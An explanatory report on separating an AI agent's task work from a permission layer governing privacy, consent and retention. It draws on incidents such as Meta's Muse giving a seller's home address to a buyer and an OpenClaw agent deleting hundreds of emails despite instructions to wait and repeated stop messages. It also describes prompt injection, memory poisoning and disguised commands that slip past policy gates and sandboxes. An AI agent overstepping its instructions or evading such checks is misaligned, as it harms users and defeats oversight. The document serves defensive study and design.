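# Separating an AI agent's work from the layer that controls its permissions, privacy and data retention

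## What AI agents do with personal data, and the terms used here

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, filling in a form, sending a message or paying a bill, until a task is done. To be useful to a particular person, it needs that person's data, often a lot of it, and authority to use the data while the person is doing something else. Someone or something has to decide what the agent may see, store, reuse, disclose or do. In a simple agent, the language model makes these decisions itself as it works. Other designs give these decisions to a separate component, the permission layer, which applies a set of rules (the policy) that people can read and change. In these designs, the model and software that plan and carry out the task are called the task agent.

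### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Grantham-Philips reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) that Muse struck a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address for the pickup. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was not there and had no idea anyone was coming.

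Muse had acted within its permissions, though *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) had left that question open. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, a later edit of the Associated Press story, reports that Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to Marketplace and had put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

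Singleton's finding and Robb's complaint are compatible. Robb gave permission to answer buyers, but the same setting also permitted disclosure, so a stranger who asked for the address got it. Most people would treat those as different decisions. Sood makes the same distinction, saying that deciding when someone should come to your home is a different kind of responsibility from answering endless availability messages or haggling within a price range the seller has set. "Always allow" is a standing rule, which is a rule that a person sets in advance and that covers future cases, including cases the person has not thought of.

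Muse made a different kind of error on another of Robb's listings when it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that one as the agent's mistake. A more reliable model would presumably have held to the minimum price, but it would still have sent the address.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate checker, a second agent called the Sentinel, which runs apart from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also says that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. If the description is accurate, the Sentinel approved the reply containing the address under a rule that allowed it. Separating the checker from the worker does not help much when the rule is too broad.

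### One address, followed through an agent

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes how an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step towards the goal, takes an action, reads the result and plans the next step, until nothing is left to do. The action is usually a tool call, a short structured request that names an outside function and supplies the values it needs. The model only writes the request, and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result.

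A user might tell a generic selling agent (not Muse in particular), "sell my keyboard, at least $80, pickup at 14 Elm Street." That message goes into the context window, the text a model can use at one moment. The window also holds the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and any data the agent has retrieved. Anything in the window can appear in what the model writes next.

The agent now has to connect to the marketplace. Agents increasingly connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools and data sources. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* compares it to USB-C, one plug for many devices. The marketplace's MCP server supplies a list of available actions, such as "create listing" or "send message", and that list also goes into the context window. The model picks "create listing" and fills in the details, which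 may well include the full street address, although a listing needs only the neighbourhood.

A buyer writes back to ask where to come. The agent's software puts the question into the context window, next to the address, and the model drafts a reply. The agent sends the address out again, this time as a value in a "send message" call, and it ends up on the marketplace's servers and the buyer's phone.

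After the sale, the agent may write a note to its memory store, a database outside the model where it keeps information between sessions. The note might read "lives at 14 Elm Street, usually home after six." This is a derived copy, meaning a summary, inference, index entry or log that the system makes from an original piece of data. Half of this note is something the user never typed. When the user asks for help with dinner invitations a month later, the software retrieves the note and puts the address into a new context window for a purpose unrelated to the sale. Logs of the tool calls may also contain the address. Deleting the original conversation would leave most of these copies in place.

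### Why a filter on the final answer no longer suffices

With a chatbot, a leak would appear in the reply to the user, which a filter could scan before it went out. In the keyboard sale, the agent disclosed the information in a message to someone else, and the user, Robb, got an update only after the buyer had come. A filter on that update would have been too late to prevent the disclosure.

Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why a single check at the end fails. An agent draws on many sources, and each exposes data differently. A company database usually comes with rules about who may read which rows. A spreadsheet on a disk usually has none, so an agent that can open the file can read all of it. A search index built over private documents can leak data through the passages it returns. An attacker can also recover text from the numerical encodings of those passages, and the index's ranking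 scores can reveal that a particular document is in the collection.

An agent's intermediate steps can also reveal personal data. A database query shows which records the agent was looking for, even if the answer mentions none of them, and the values in a tool call may combine facts from several sources. Steps that each comply with the policy can also together disclose something that none discloses alone, which Lahjouji and Colaco call compositional leakage. For example, one message gives the seller's street and another mentions the week the seller is away.

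An agent with lasting memory can carry data from one task or session into another. When several people share the agent, it can reveal one person's data to someone else, and researchers have built inputs that make an agent reveal other users' stored records. Because agents write to memory as they work, an outsider can also plant text there that steers their later behavior.

Delegated authority makes any mistake more serious, because the agent acts with its user's credentials, which often give access to far more than the task requires. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to read, and can use them to target everything those credentials give access to.

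The remaining reason is that protecting data makes an agent less useful. An agent that never gives out an address cannot arrange a pickup. This tradeoff applies to any safeguard, wherever it sits, so making the last filter stricter until nothing gets past it would not solve the problem.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tried to measure how much leakage a check of only the final output misses in systems where one agent coordinates several others. They built 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a vault *V* of private fields and a smaller set *A* of the fields the task requires. A leak occurs when a field in *V* but not in *A* appears in any channel. The test scores similarity of meaning, so a paraphrase counts. The benchmark covers seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, values sent to tools, data returned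 by tools, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produce. The large-scale measurements cover three of them.

| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| At least one of these | 68.9% |

The important figure for a filter is the difference between the last row and the first. In almost 42 runs out of 100, the final output was clean but private data had leaked inside the system. These runs make up about three-fifths of all runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that returned a faultless appointment confirmation after sending a patient's complete medical record to the agent that verified the booking. Single agents leaked private data in 43.2% of their final outputs, so an auditor who read only the outputs would conclude that the multi-agent design was more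 private.

The leak rates call for some caution. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are about two years old, and current ones may do better or worse. The definition of a leak is also strict. A diagnosis passed from one agent to another inside the same hospital system counts, even if no outsider reads it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this definition because systems log and store such messages, where an intruder or an infrastructure provider could get at them. The finding that messages between agents leaked at least as much as final outputs seems more reliable than the rates, because it held for every model and in all four fields.

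### Permission, consent, retention, minimisation, purpose

Everyday speech runs several of these together, and so do many settings screens.

An agent has permission to act when a system's current settings allow the action. Consent is a person's informed agreement to a particular use of data, and the person can withdraw it. A user can therefore give an agent permission without knowing what it allows, and so without consenting. Robb's agent had permission to send the address, but Robb did not believe he had consented to a stranger's visit. Apple made a similar complaint in October 2026, when it announced new controls for its Mac operating system. It wrote that agents were getting broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", Grantham-Philips reports.

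Retention refers to what data remains after a task, in what form and for how long. Data minimisation is the principle that a system should collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. For example, a scheduling agent needs a patient's name and preferred times to book an appointment, but not the diagnosis. Purpose limitation is the principle that data gathered for one purpose should not be used for another. New America points out that agents make this principle especially hard to follow because they recombine data to suit whatever the user wants next, and nobody can list those purposes beforehand.

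An example from New America's brief shows that an agent can get some of the five right and others wrong. A user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later the same user applies for disability accommodations, and the agent, unprompted, draws on the old request to recommend insurance coverage. The agent may have had permission, because the user had connected the scheduling, mapping and health tools involved. People would disagree about retention, since many would like an assistant to remember such a request and many would not. The agent broke purpose limitation by using a request made to find a therapist to recommend insurance. It also lacked consent, because the user had agreed only to a search and was never asked about the reuse, though they might have said yes. Whether the agent respected minimisation depends on what it passed on. "Needs cover for physical therapy" would probably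 be enough to compare policies, while the therapist's name and appointment dates would be too much.

If the user then disconnects the health tool, the agent loses permission at once but still has the data it collected. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen. Similarly, turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Legal rights to withdraw consent and demand erasure exist for such cases, but applying them to an agent is a separate problem.

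### Two older ideas

Computer scientists began building purpose and consent into software long before AI agents existed. In 2002 a group at IBM proposed Hippocratic databases, named after the physicians' oath. As Lahjouji and Colaco summarise the idea, the database stores purpose and consent with the data and enforces them for each access request. For example, Robb's address might be stored with the purpose "pickup, once the seller has agreed a time". The database would then withhold the address from a request made for the purpose "answer an enquiry".

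Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. The theory doesn't use secrecy as the test, because people routinely share private facts with doctors, banks and friends. It describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). In the keyboard sale, the sender was Robb, through Muse, the recipient was a prospective buyer, the subject was also Robb, and the information was a home address. These four match an ordinary second-hand sale, which may be why "always allow" looked harmless. The flow broke the transmission principle, which is that sellers give out their address only after they have agreed to be at home.

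The subject of the data is often someone other than the user. An agent that reads your inbox also reads what friends and family sent you, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that", as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips. The account holder controls the permission setting, and the friends and family have no setting of their own.

Neither idea applies to agents unchanged. Lahjouji and Colaco note that such foundations were made for data at rest and one-off releases, neither of which describes how an agent uses data. A purpose label is attached to a record in a database. Once an agent has read the record into its context window and written a summary, the summary has no label unless another mechanism copies it over. People can use contextual integrity to describe what went wrong, but software applying a norm needs a value for each parameter when the data is sent. For Robb's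 address, the value that mattered was whether he had agreed to be at home that evening, and only Robb could have supplied it.

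## How a separate permission layer is built, and why

A permission layer could have held back the message with Robb's address until he confirmed that he would be at home. To do that, it has to intercept the message before it is sent, find the rule that covers it and ask the seller. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes open-source software that works this way, in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish.

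### From proposal to record

Suppose the generic selling agent from the keyboard example runs on Agentao, and a buyer asks where to come. The model writes a call to the "send message" function, with a reply that contains "14 Elm Street". Agentao treats the call as a proposal, whereas a simple agent's software would carry it out at once. Agentao gives the proposal an identifier, rejects it if the tool does not exist or the values make no sense, and otherwise passes it to a decision procedure.

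Jin and colleagues write the procedure as a function *D*(*t*, *a*, *σ*, *P*) that returns allow, ask or deny. Here *t* is the tool, *a* the values in the call, *σ* the current state of the session and *P* the policy. Each rule in the policy sets conditions on the tool, the values and the state, and its outcome applies only when all three conditions hold. A rule for the keyboard sale might have the outcome "ask" if the tool is "send message", the text contains the home address, and the seller has not confirmed a pickup time. Robb's "always allow" amounted to a rule with a condition on the tool alone.

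The procedure goes through six steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. Deny anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. In a read-only session, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny anything forbidden for this particular run.
4. Go through the rules set by the user or the host application (the program in which the agent runs) and take the outcome of the first that matches.
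5. Do the same with the default rules of the session's mode.
6. If nothing has matched, ask if the tool's description calls for confirmation, and otherwise allow.

A ban set for one run overrides any broader permission because it is checked earlier. Among the user's own rules, however, a general "allow all messages" rule placed above the address rule would apply first, and the address would go out. The last step allows a call if no rule mentions the tool and the tool's description does not call for confirmation.

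When the outcome is "ask", the host application shows the proposed action to the user, who can cancel it. After a denial, Agentao tells the model not to pursue the same end by other means. The model might not follow this instruction, but a second attempt would have to pass the same procedure. Agentao runs the approved calls and cleans up their results, redacting where needed, before they enter the context window. It logs each decision before the action starts, then logs the action's start and end, so an auditor can match every action to the decision that allowed it.

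### Where the checkpoints sit

The same procedure covers several kinds of request, and each leaves a different gap.

| Checkpoint | What Agentao does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data reads | Sends file, search and web requests through the procedure | The read-only mode permits ordinary reading, so a private file needs its own rule |
| Tool calls | Treats local tools and outside MCP tools alike | A tool may do more than its description suggests |
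| Memory writes | Ties each record to one user or project, and blocks writes in planning mode | A permitted note may hold more than the task needs |
| Delegation | Records which agent started which, and checks the helper's own tool calls | The briefing given to the helper may contain private data |

A host application can also hide a tool from the model. Jin and colleagues still treat the decision procedure as the actual barrier, because a shorter tool list only limits what the model is likely to propose. They illustrate the design with three worked cases but report no measurements of its accuracy or overhead, so the argument for separation needs other evidence.

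### The reference monitor and separation of duties

Both ideas behind the design are older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, warned that one of those people could probably write a program to take over the operating system, because every known team of testers that had tried to break into such systems had succeeded. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

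Anderson insisted on small size because a team's failure to break into a system does not prove that the system is secure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) added that flaws in access control do not show up in normal use, because ordinary users rarely try forbidden routes. Somebody therefore has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is realistic only if there are few lines.

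Saltzer and Schroeder also held that access should require permission, so that anything nobody has thought about stays blocked. By that standard, the last step of Agentao's procedure has the wrong default for any tool that can send or delete.

A task agent is closer to Anderson's malicious user than to an ordinary program, because prompt injection can make it act against its owner. This is a reason to keep the permission check outside the agent, but it doesn't settle who should approve the agent's actions. Accountants have long used separation of duties, under which the person who proposes a payment cannot also approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder apply a similar principle to computers, which they compare to a lock that needs two keys.

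### The deleted inbox

The simplest alternative to a separate layer is to tell the agent to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, did this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop three times, the last time writing "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer to stop it by hand. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

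Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to free space in the context window. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but in her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports this only as her belief.

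An experiment modelled on the incident makes it plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

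In the other two sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction had survived. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Forgetting therefore explains most of the failures but not all. It also would not explain why Yue's stop messages had no effect, since she sent them after the deletions had begun.

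Instructions worked better in other tests. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that remained fully visible, but the models broke rules in 30% of runs after compaction. Restoring the rule after each summary returned violations to zero. A visible instruction can therefore work very well, depending on the model, the wording and the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from Yue's case only that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

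If a permission layer had held the rule "deletion: ask" outside the context window, compaction could not have removed it, and every deletion would have needed Yue's approval even if the model had lost her request. But the screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent working through typed terminal commands, not through a tool named "delete email", so a rule attached to such a tool would not have applied. The layer has to recognise deletion in whatever form the agent writes it, or limit what commands can do.

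### Four roles between the agent and the computer

Jing (2026) measured how hard that is in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. In the paper's design, a planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor rechecks the approval before running it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The planner can submit either a typed command or a structured request that names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret command syntax.

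Jing built 313 test cases and assumed that an attacker completely controls the agent. The cases include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 disguised ones, such as reaching a protected folder through a link or using Python in place of the usual command. Others tamper with approvals or deliberately break parts of the system. The percentages for disguised attacks exclude five that could never have run.

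| Set-up | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Dangerous actions wrongly allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Four roles, with a check on the approved file | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system limit on the files and functions a program can reach. It accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7% and could be used without separating roles, so Jing warns against crediting the whole improvement to the four-role design. The largest gain comes from adding a simple gate where there was none.

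The 7.7% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When the relevant attacks were run on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded (7.6%), but none of these were among the five the model had predicted. The real sandbox blocked a program from writing outside its workspace but let it delete a file on a different disk volume.

In all these figures, Jing counts "ask" as a yes, assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request. If an attentive person answered instead, fewer dangerous actions would get through. The same assumption makes instructions look weak in Jing's side experiment, which told three current models to require approval for anything dangerous. They let through 89.8% to 100% of disguised attacks, but that count includes some requests for confirmation. The models' answers also varied between runs. Even at the setting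 meant to make output most repeatable, all five repetitions of a case gave the same answer only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate had wrongly refused none of them. The refusals occurred because the gate permitted work in a temporary folder that the sandbox's settings did not allow. The gate used no language model and took 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision with an empty log. Decisions took longer as the log grew, and finding a fresh approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds. A better search method cut that to under 1 millisecond.

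Jing's results also test the claim that a small component is easier to verify. The system had only 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, but it still had four defects. Design review caught none of them, and they were exposed by running real attacks. In one, the approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Another let an agent use one approval repeatedly. A third was a programming error that blocked legitimate requests, which made the system look stricter than it was. The system's small size probably helped Jing find and repair these defects, but it did not prevent them.

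The requirement that nobody can alter the reference monitor was just as hard to meet, because the gate was tamper-resistant only while the sandbox was in place. In one run without the sandbox, two attack commands reached the live system through a network route and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from later runs.

### Changing the agent and changing the rules

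Convenience is another argument for separation. If the policy is a file outside the agent, people can change it without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. They can also adjust the agent without revisiting its permissions. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) is motivated by this second need, and describes a pilot system for financial firms. Staff at these firms keep changing the agent's persona, meaning its instructions, tone and self-description, while compliance rules require a stable record of its actions.

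In a language-model agent, both kinds of content are plain text in the same context window. An edit such as "refactor more aggressively" might change a coding agent's style, or might lead it to alter files it should leave alone, and nothing in the text shows which. Xi concedes that a single system could apply different rules to each kind, but it would need labelled edits, a gate outside the model and a record that stays stable when the persona changes. Xi argues that this amounts to rebuilding the separation inside one system with more engineering work. The argument is about the amount of work and does not prove that a single system must fail.

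Xi's design keeps the persona in a loosely controlled area and the work in a strictly controlled one, with a checked connection between them. Work orders go into the strictly controlled area and status summaries come back. Client documents stay there, except for some material that leaves after a filter has masked it.

Xi tested whether the idea carried over to another field by running a controlled replication with coding agents. The agents followed a fixed procedure of writing code, checking it and reporting, while Xi switched the persona from one programming style to another. Xi tested five models for five rounds each.

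- With the persona kept apart, the procedure stayed the same in all 25 rounds, although the style of the code changed.
- When Xi rewrote the procedure itself, the agents' steps changed in all 25.
- When Xi connected the persona to the procedure and added "skip the test step", the steps again changed in all 25.

Xi points out that the first result was guaranteed, because the persona text had no route to the procedure. The other two results confirm that the procedure could change and that the missing connection protected it. Together, the three results show that the mechanism works as built, but they do not compare the design with an ordinary coding agent.

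In an earlier version of the financial system, the persona also had no effect on controlled work, but only because nobody had connected the two. When Xi connected them, text in the persona changed what the agent produced, though not its sequence of tools or its approvals. A developer could have made the same connection later without noticing that it removed a safeguard.

The checks took less than 0.2% of task time in every setting tested. In the financial pilot, they took 69 milliseconds of a task lasting about 63 seconds, or 0.11%. Xi recommends the full design only where several people manage the agent, someone must be able to audit its actions, and the persona is likely to change often. Elsewhere, a single system has less overhead. A person with one private assistant whose settings rarely change would not meet these conditions but could still use a simple gate.

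Making permissions easy to change creates a danger, which Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated with a user called O'Hara. To know whether O'Hara can open a file, one must check the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, and whether O'Hara can change who may change them. Similarly, a task agent that can edit its own policy file has every permission the file could grant. Jing therefore keeps the policy outside the agent's reach, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration.

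A policy held outside the agent can also serve several agents. Jing's gate returns the same decision for the same action, whichever model proposed it. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and applies the user's rules to each call, so it doesn't have to belong to any one agent. Both demonstrations are still partial, since Jing has not tested complete tasks across different models and Yan's proxy handles only one server at a time. Sharing a policy also spreads its mistakes, because one careless "always allow" would apply to every agent that uses it.

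### Rules without context, and models that make mistakes

A fixed rule can hold every deletion until a person approves it, but it cannot determine whether a buyer is genuine or whether a message without an address still reveals where the seller lives. The task agent can judge these better because it has read the whole conversation, but it is also the component that an attacker can mislead.

One approach is to have a second model judge the agent's actions. Consumer Reports' *Designing AI Agents That Work for You, Part 2* proposes three agents to handle a customer's dealings with companies. A subordinate pursues the customer's goal, a supervisor can block its actions, and a scribe reads their exchange and records the decision and the reasons in a permanent log. The customer can adjust what the supervisor should guard against. Consumer Reports argues that one agent responsible for both safety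 and a good result will do worse than separate agents that check each other. This is plausible, but the proposal doesn't test it. Meta's Sentinel divides the work in the same way.

Separation of duties can fail when one agent supervises another. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". The supervisor may also be fooled if it reads the same planted instruction as the subordinate.

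Models also make ordinary mistakes. Yan's proxy uses a model to sort tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. In a test on 100 tools it had not seen before, the model's labels included the main action that people had identified for 90% of the tools, and matched people's full set of labels for 69%. Yan had chosen many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so everyday accuracy may be higher. The model relies on each tool's name, description and input format, which a dishonest provider could write to mislead it. The proxy refers uncertain cases to the user, but a confident error leads it to apply the wrong rule.

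A rule that looks mechanical can still depend on a fallible model. In one of Agentao's worked examples, a reply to a customer is sent automatically if a confidence score is at least 0.9. The model writes that score as part of the tool call, so the task agent supplies the number used to determine whether it may act.

A safer arrangement lets a model restrict an agent's actions but never permit them. Agentao's add-ons can deny an action, or turn an "allow" into an "ask". A mistaken model may then block useful work or miss a threat, but it cannot allow an action that a fixed rule forbids. Jing suggests a similar combination, in which a model considers context but the final decision follows fixed rules, and leaves it for future work. Questions that neither the model nor the rules can settle go to the user, who may not be a reliable judge either. In Yan's experiment, participants had personally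 approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead under rules they had written.

### Delay, and another store of private data

Waiting for a person to answer is a stronger objection to separation than computing time, which is a weak one on Jing's and Xi's figures. Xi's percentages don't include that wait. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. Jing's gate treats silence as a refusal after a set time. In Agentao's example, an unattended agent that compiles a daily digest needs all its permissions in advance, and the run stops with an error if the agent can't work around a denied operation. The user therefore has to choose between answering questions, granting broader permission beforehand and finding the work unfinished in the morning.

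The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a layer that checks every request can see every request, including the ones it denies. To enforce "never send my home address", the layer needs the address or something derived from it. Anderson warned in 1972 that gathering data and control in one place made computers an especially attractive target, and a permission layer for someone's mail, money and health records would be such a target. Jin and colleagues advise treating Agentao's logs and memory as sensitive data.

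Some of this exposure exists even without the layer, because a simple agent already has the mail in its context window and leaves copies in its logs. A well-designed layer can reduce the number of copies elsewhere. Consumer Reports recommends that the system limit the personal data it gives to its language models and let users retract that data at any time. Agentao removes sensitive details from the events it shows to the host application, and Xi's connection returns a task's status instead of the documents. These measures replace many loosely guarded copies with one that needs strong protection. They are worthwhile only if the layer itself stores little and the task agent receives less data.

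## How a person's wishes become rules, and how people use them

A permission layer can enforce only the rules someone has given it. A company could write the same rules for all its customers, for example that an agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that such a rule suits neither a customer who books through a specialist travel service nor one who never wants the agent to send them. They surveyed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, in which the rules can differ from user to user.

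### From a sentence to a decision

Michael and Roesner break the process into three parts. Specification covers how the user states a policy and in what form the system records it. Derivation is how the system turns that statement into an internal rule. Enforcement is how the system catches violations while the agent runs.

A user who wants to let an agent see their July calendar might, depending on the system, type "the agent may see my July calendar", choose "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, label the calendar as private, fill in a rule with a fixed format, or write a small program. In five of the 21 systems the user states nothing, and a language model predicts the policy from the request and its context.

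| System | What the user provides | How it becomes an internal rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Only the request | A model predicts a policy for the task | Ordinary code |
| AirGapAgent | A sentence | There is no internal rule | A model judges compliance |
| FORGE | Sentences | A model translates them into formal rules | Ordinary code |
| IsolateGPT | A choice from a menu | The system uses the choice as it stands | Ordinary code and the user's answers |
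| MiniScope | A choice from a menu | A fixed procedure converts it into security labels | Ordinary code |
| PRUDENTIA | Security labels | The system uses them as they stand | Ordinary code and the user's answers |
| Progent | Rules in a fixed format | The system uses them as they stand | Ordinary code |
| AgentSpec | Any rule, even a program | The system uses it as it stands | Code that a model generates from the policy in advance |

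The systems differ mainly in where a language model can introduce a mistake. Progent requires somebody to learn a rule-writing language, but no model is involved after the rule is written. Conseca has a model write a new policy for every task. The model works only from trusted material such as the user's request, so a web page with planted instructions cannot influence the policy, but the user has no direct say in it either. AirGapAgent relies on a model's judgement for enforcement, and the model may decide the same case differently another time.

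In their survey, Michael and Roesner found three aims among the proposals. Twelve systems try to spare the user effort. Eleven write their rules in a formal notation, so a computer can check that each rule is well formed. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, so decisions don't depend on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims, and that PRUDENTIA and AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) come closest. PRUDENTIA still requires effort from the user, who must decide about exceptions on every query. AC4A lacks a full formal definition of its rules, and its enforcement depends on functions that outside developers write.

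The survey's lists weaken this conclusion, because FORGE appears under all three aims, an overlap that Michael and Roesner do not discuss. FORGE's users write in ordinary language, a model translates what they write into rules in a formal notation, and ordinary code applies those rules. But a well-formed rule can still misstate what the user meant, and none of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

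Most of the proposals also treat a policy as something people set once. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents did better on this point, though they had other weaknesses.

### The July calendar in AC4A

AC4A attaches permissions to resources, the things an agent might access, such as a month of a calendar or the last five transactions on a credit card. The calendar's developer describes its contents as a tree, in which years contain months and months contain days, and lists the possible actions, usually read, write and create. Each permission pairs a place in the tree with an action.

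A user who types "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule" gets a proposal from a language model, which the user can correct before accepting:

Year(2026)::Month(July), read

The original wish did not mention a year. AC4A also accepts a question mark in place of a value, so Year(?)::Month(July) would allow access to every July, past and future.

Suppose the agent now requests all events from 1 to 31 July. AC4A intercepts the call and asks a function supplied by the calendar's developer which permissions the call needs. A further function, also from the developer, subtracts what the agent has from what it needs:

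difference(*Need*, *Have*) → *Remaining*

AC4A checks each action separately. It subtracts the granted permissions one by one from those the call needs, and allows the call if nothing remains. Here the call needs permission for July 2026, which the agent has, so AC4A allows it.

A request for 15 July to 15 August fails. If the developer's function rounds up to whole months, the request needs July and August. Subtracting the granted July leaves August, which the dashboard shows as the missing permission. Adding a dentist's appointment on 10 July also fails, because that needs "create" permission and the user granted only "read". Sharma and Grossman demonstrated both kinds of refusal by giving an agent permission only to read June. The agent could not read July or create an event on 29 June. The same permission also worked when the agent used a web browser, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts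 of the page before the agent sees it.

Removing a permission is less predictable. Suppose the user grants read access to July, and later to all of 2026 so that the agent can plan a holiday. Two permissions now cover July. In August the user removes the July permission, reasonably expecting the agent to lose access to that month, but the agent can still read it under the permission for the year. AC4A would have flagged the July permission as redundant if the user had granted the year first. Because the user granted July first, AC4A keeps both permissions, and Sharma and Grossman leave the user to manage the overlap. Access to a year always includes its months, so a user who wanted to open all of 2026 except July would have to remove the year and grant the other eleven months separately. Someone who wants to withdraw access therefore needs to see what the agent can still reach as well as a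 list of active permissions.

The rule can also miss the wish in other ways:

- Permissions last until someone removes them, so the July permission still holds in December.
- An event marked "weekly" in July reveals something about August.
- In the usual set of actions, "write" covers both changing and deleting. A user who lets the agent move one appointment also lets it delete another on the same day.
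- AC4A has no simple way to express a limit such as "purchases under $200".

AC4A relies on the developer's functions being correct. If one reports that a call needs only January when the call reads into February, AC4A enforces the wrong requirement without detecting the error. On web pages, anything that nobody has mapped stays visible, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should require permission. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the system's most significant practical limitation. They tested AC4A on a game and a flight booking but did not measure how often the language model mistranslates a wish. AC4A also has a YOLO mode for users who find refusals tiresome, in which a model grants any permission the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

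### Rules about consequences

To use AC4A, a person has to think about where data is kept. Yan's rules are instead based on what an action does: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or accessing private information. For each, the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never". A single "never" for deletion covers the mailbox, the calendar and the file store, whoever makes them.

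Somebody still has to determine which tools have which consequences. AC4A leaves the equivalent job to developers, while Yan's proxy gives it to the language model. On 100 unseen tools, the model matched people's full set of labels for 69.0% and their main action for 90.0%. Matching the full set is demanding, since reporting only that a tool sends, when it also deletes, counts as an error. On all 120 tools, including 20 that Yan used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the full set for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a simpler program that looked for words such as "delete".

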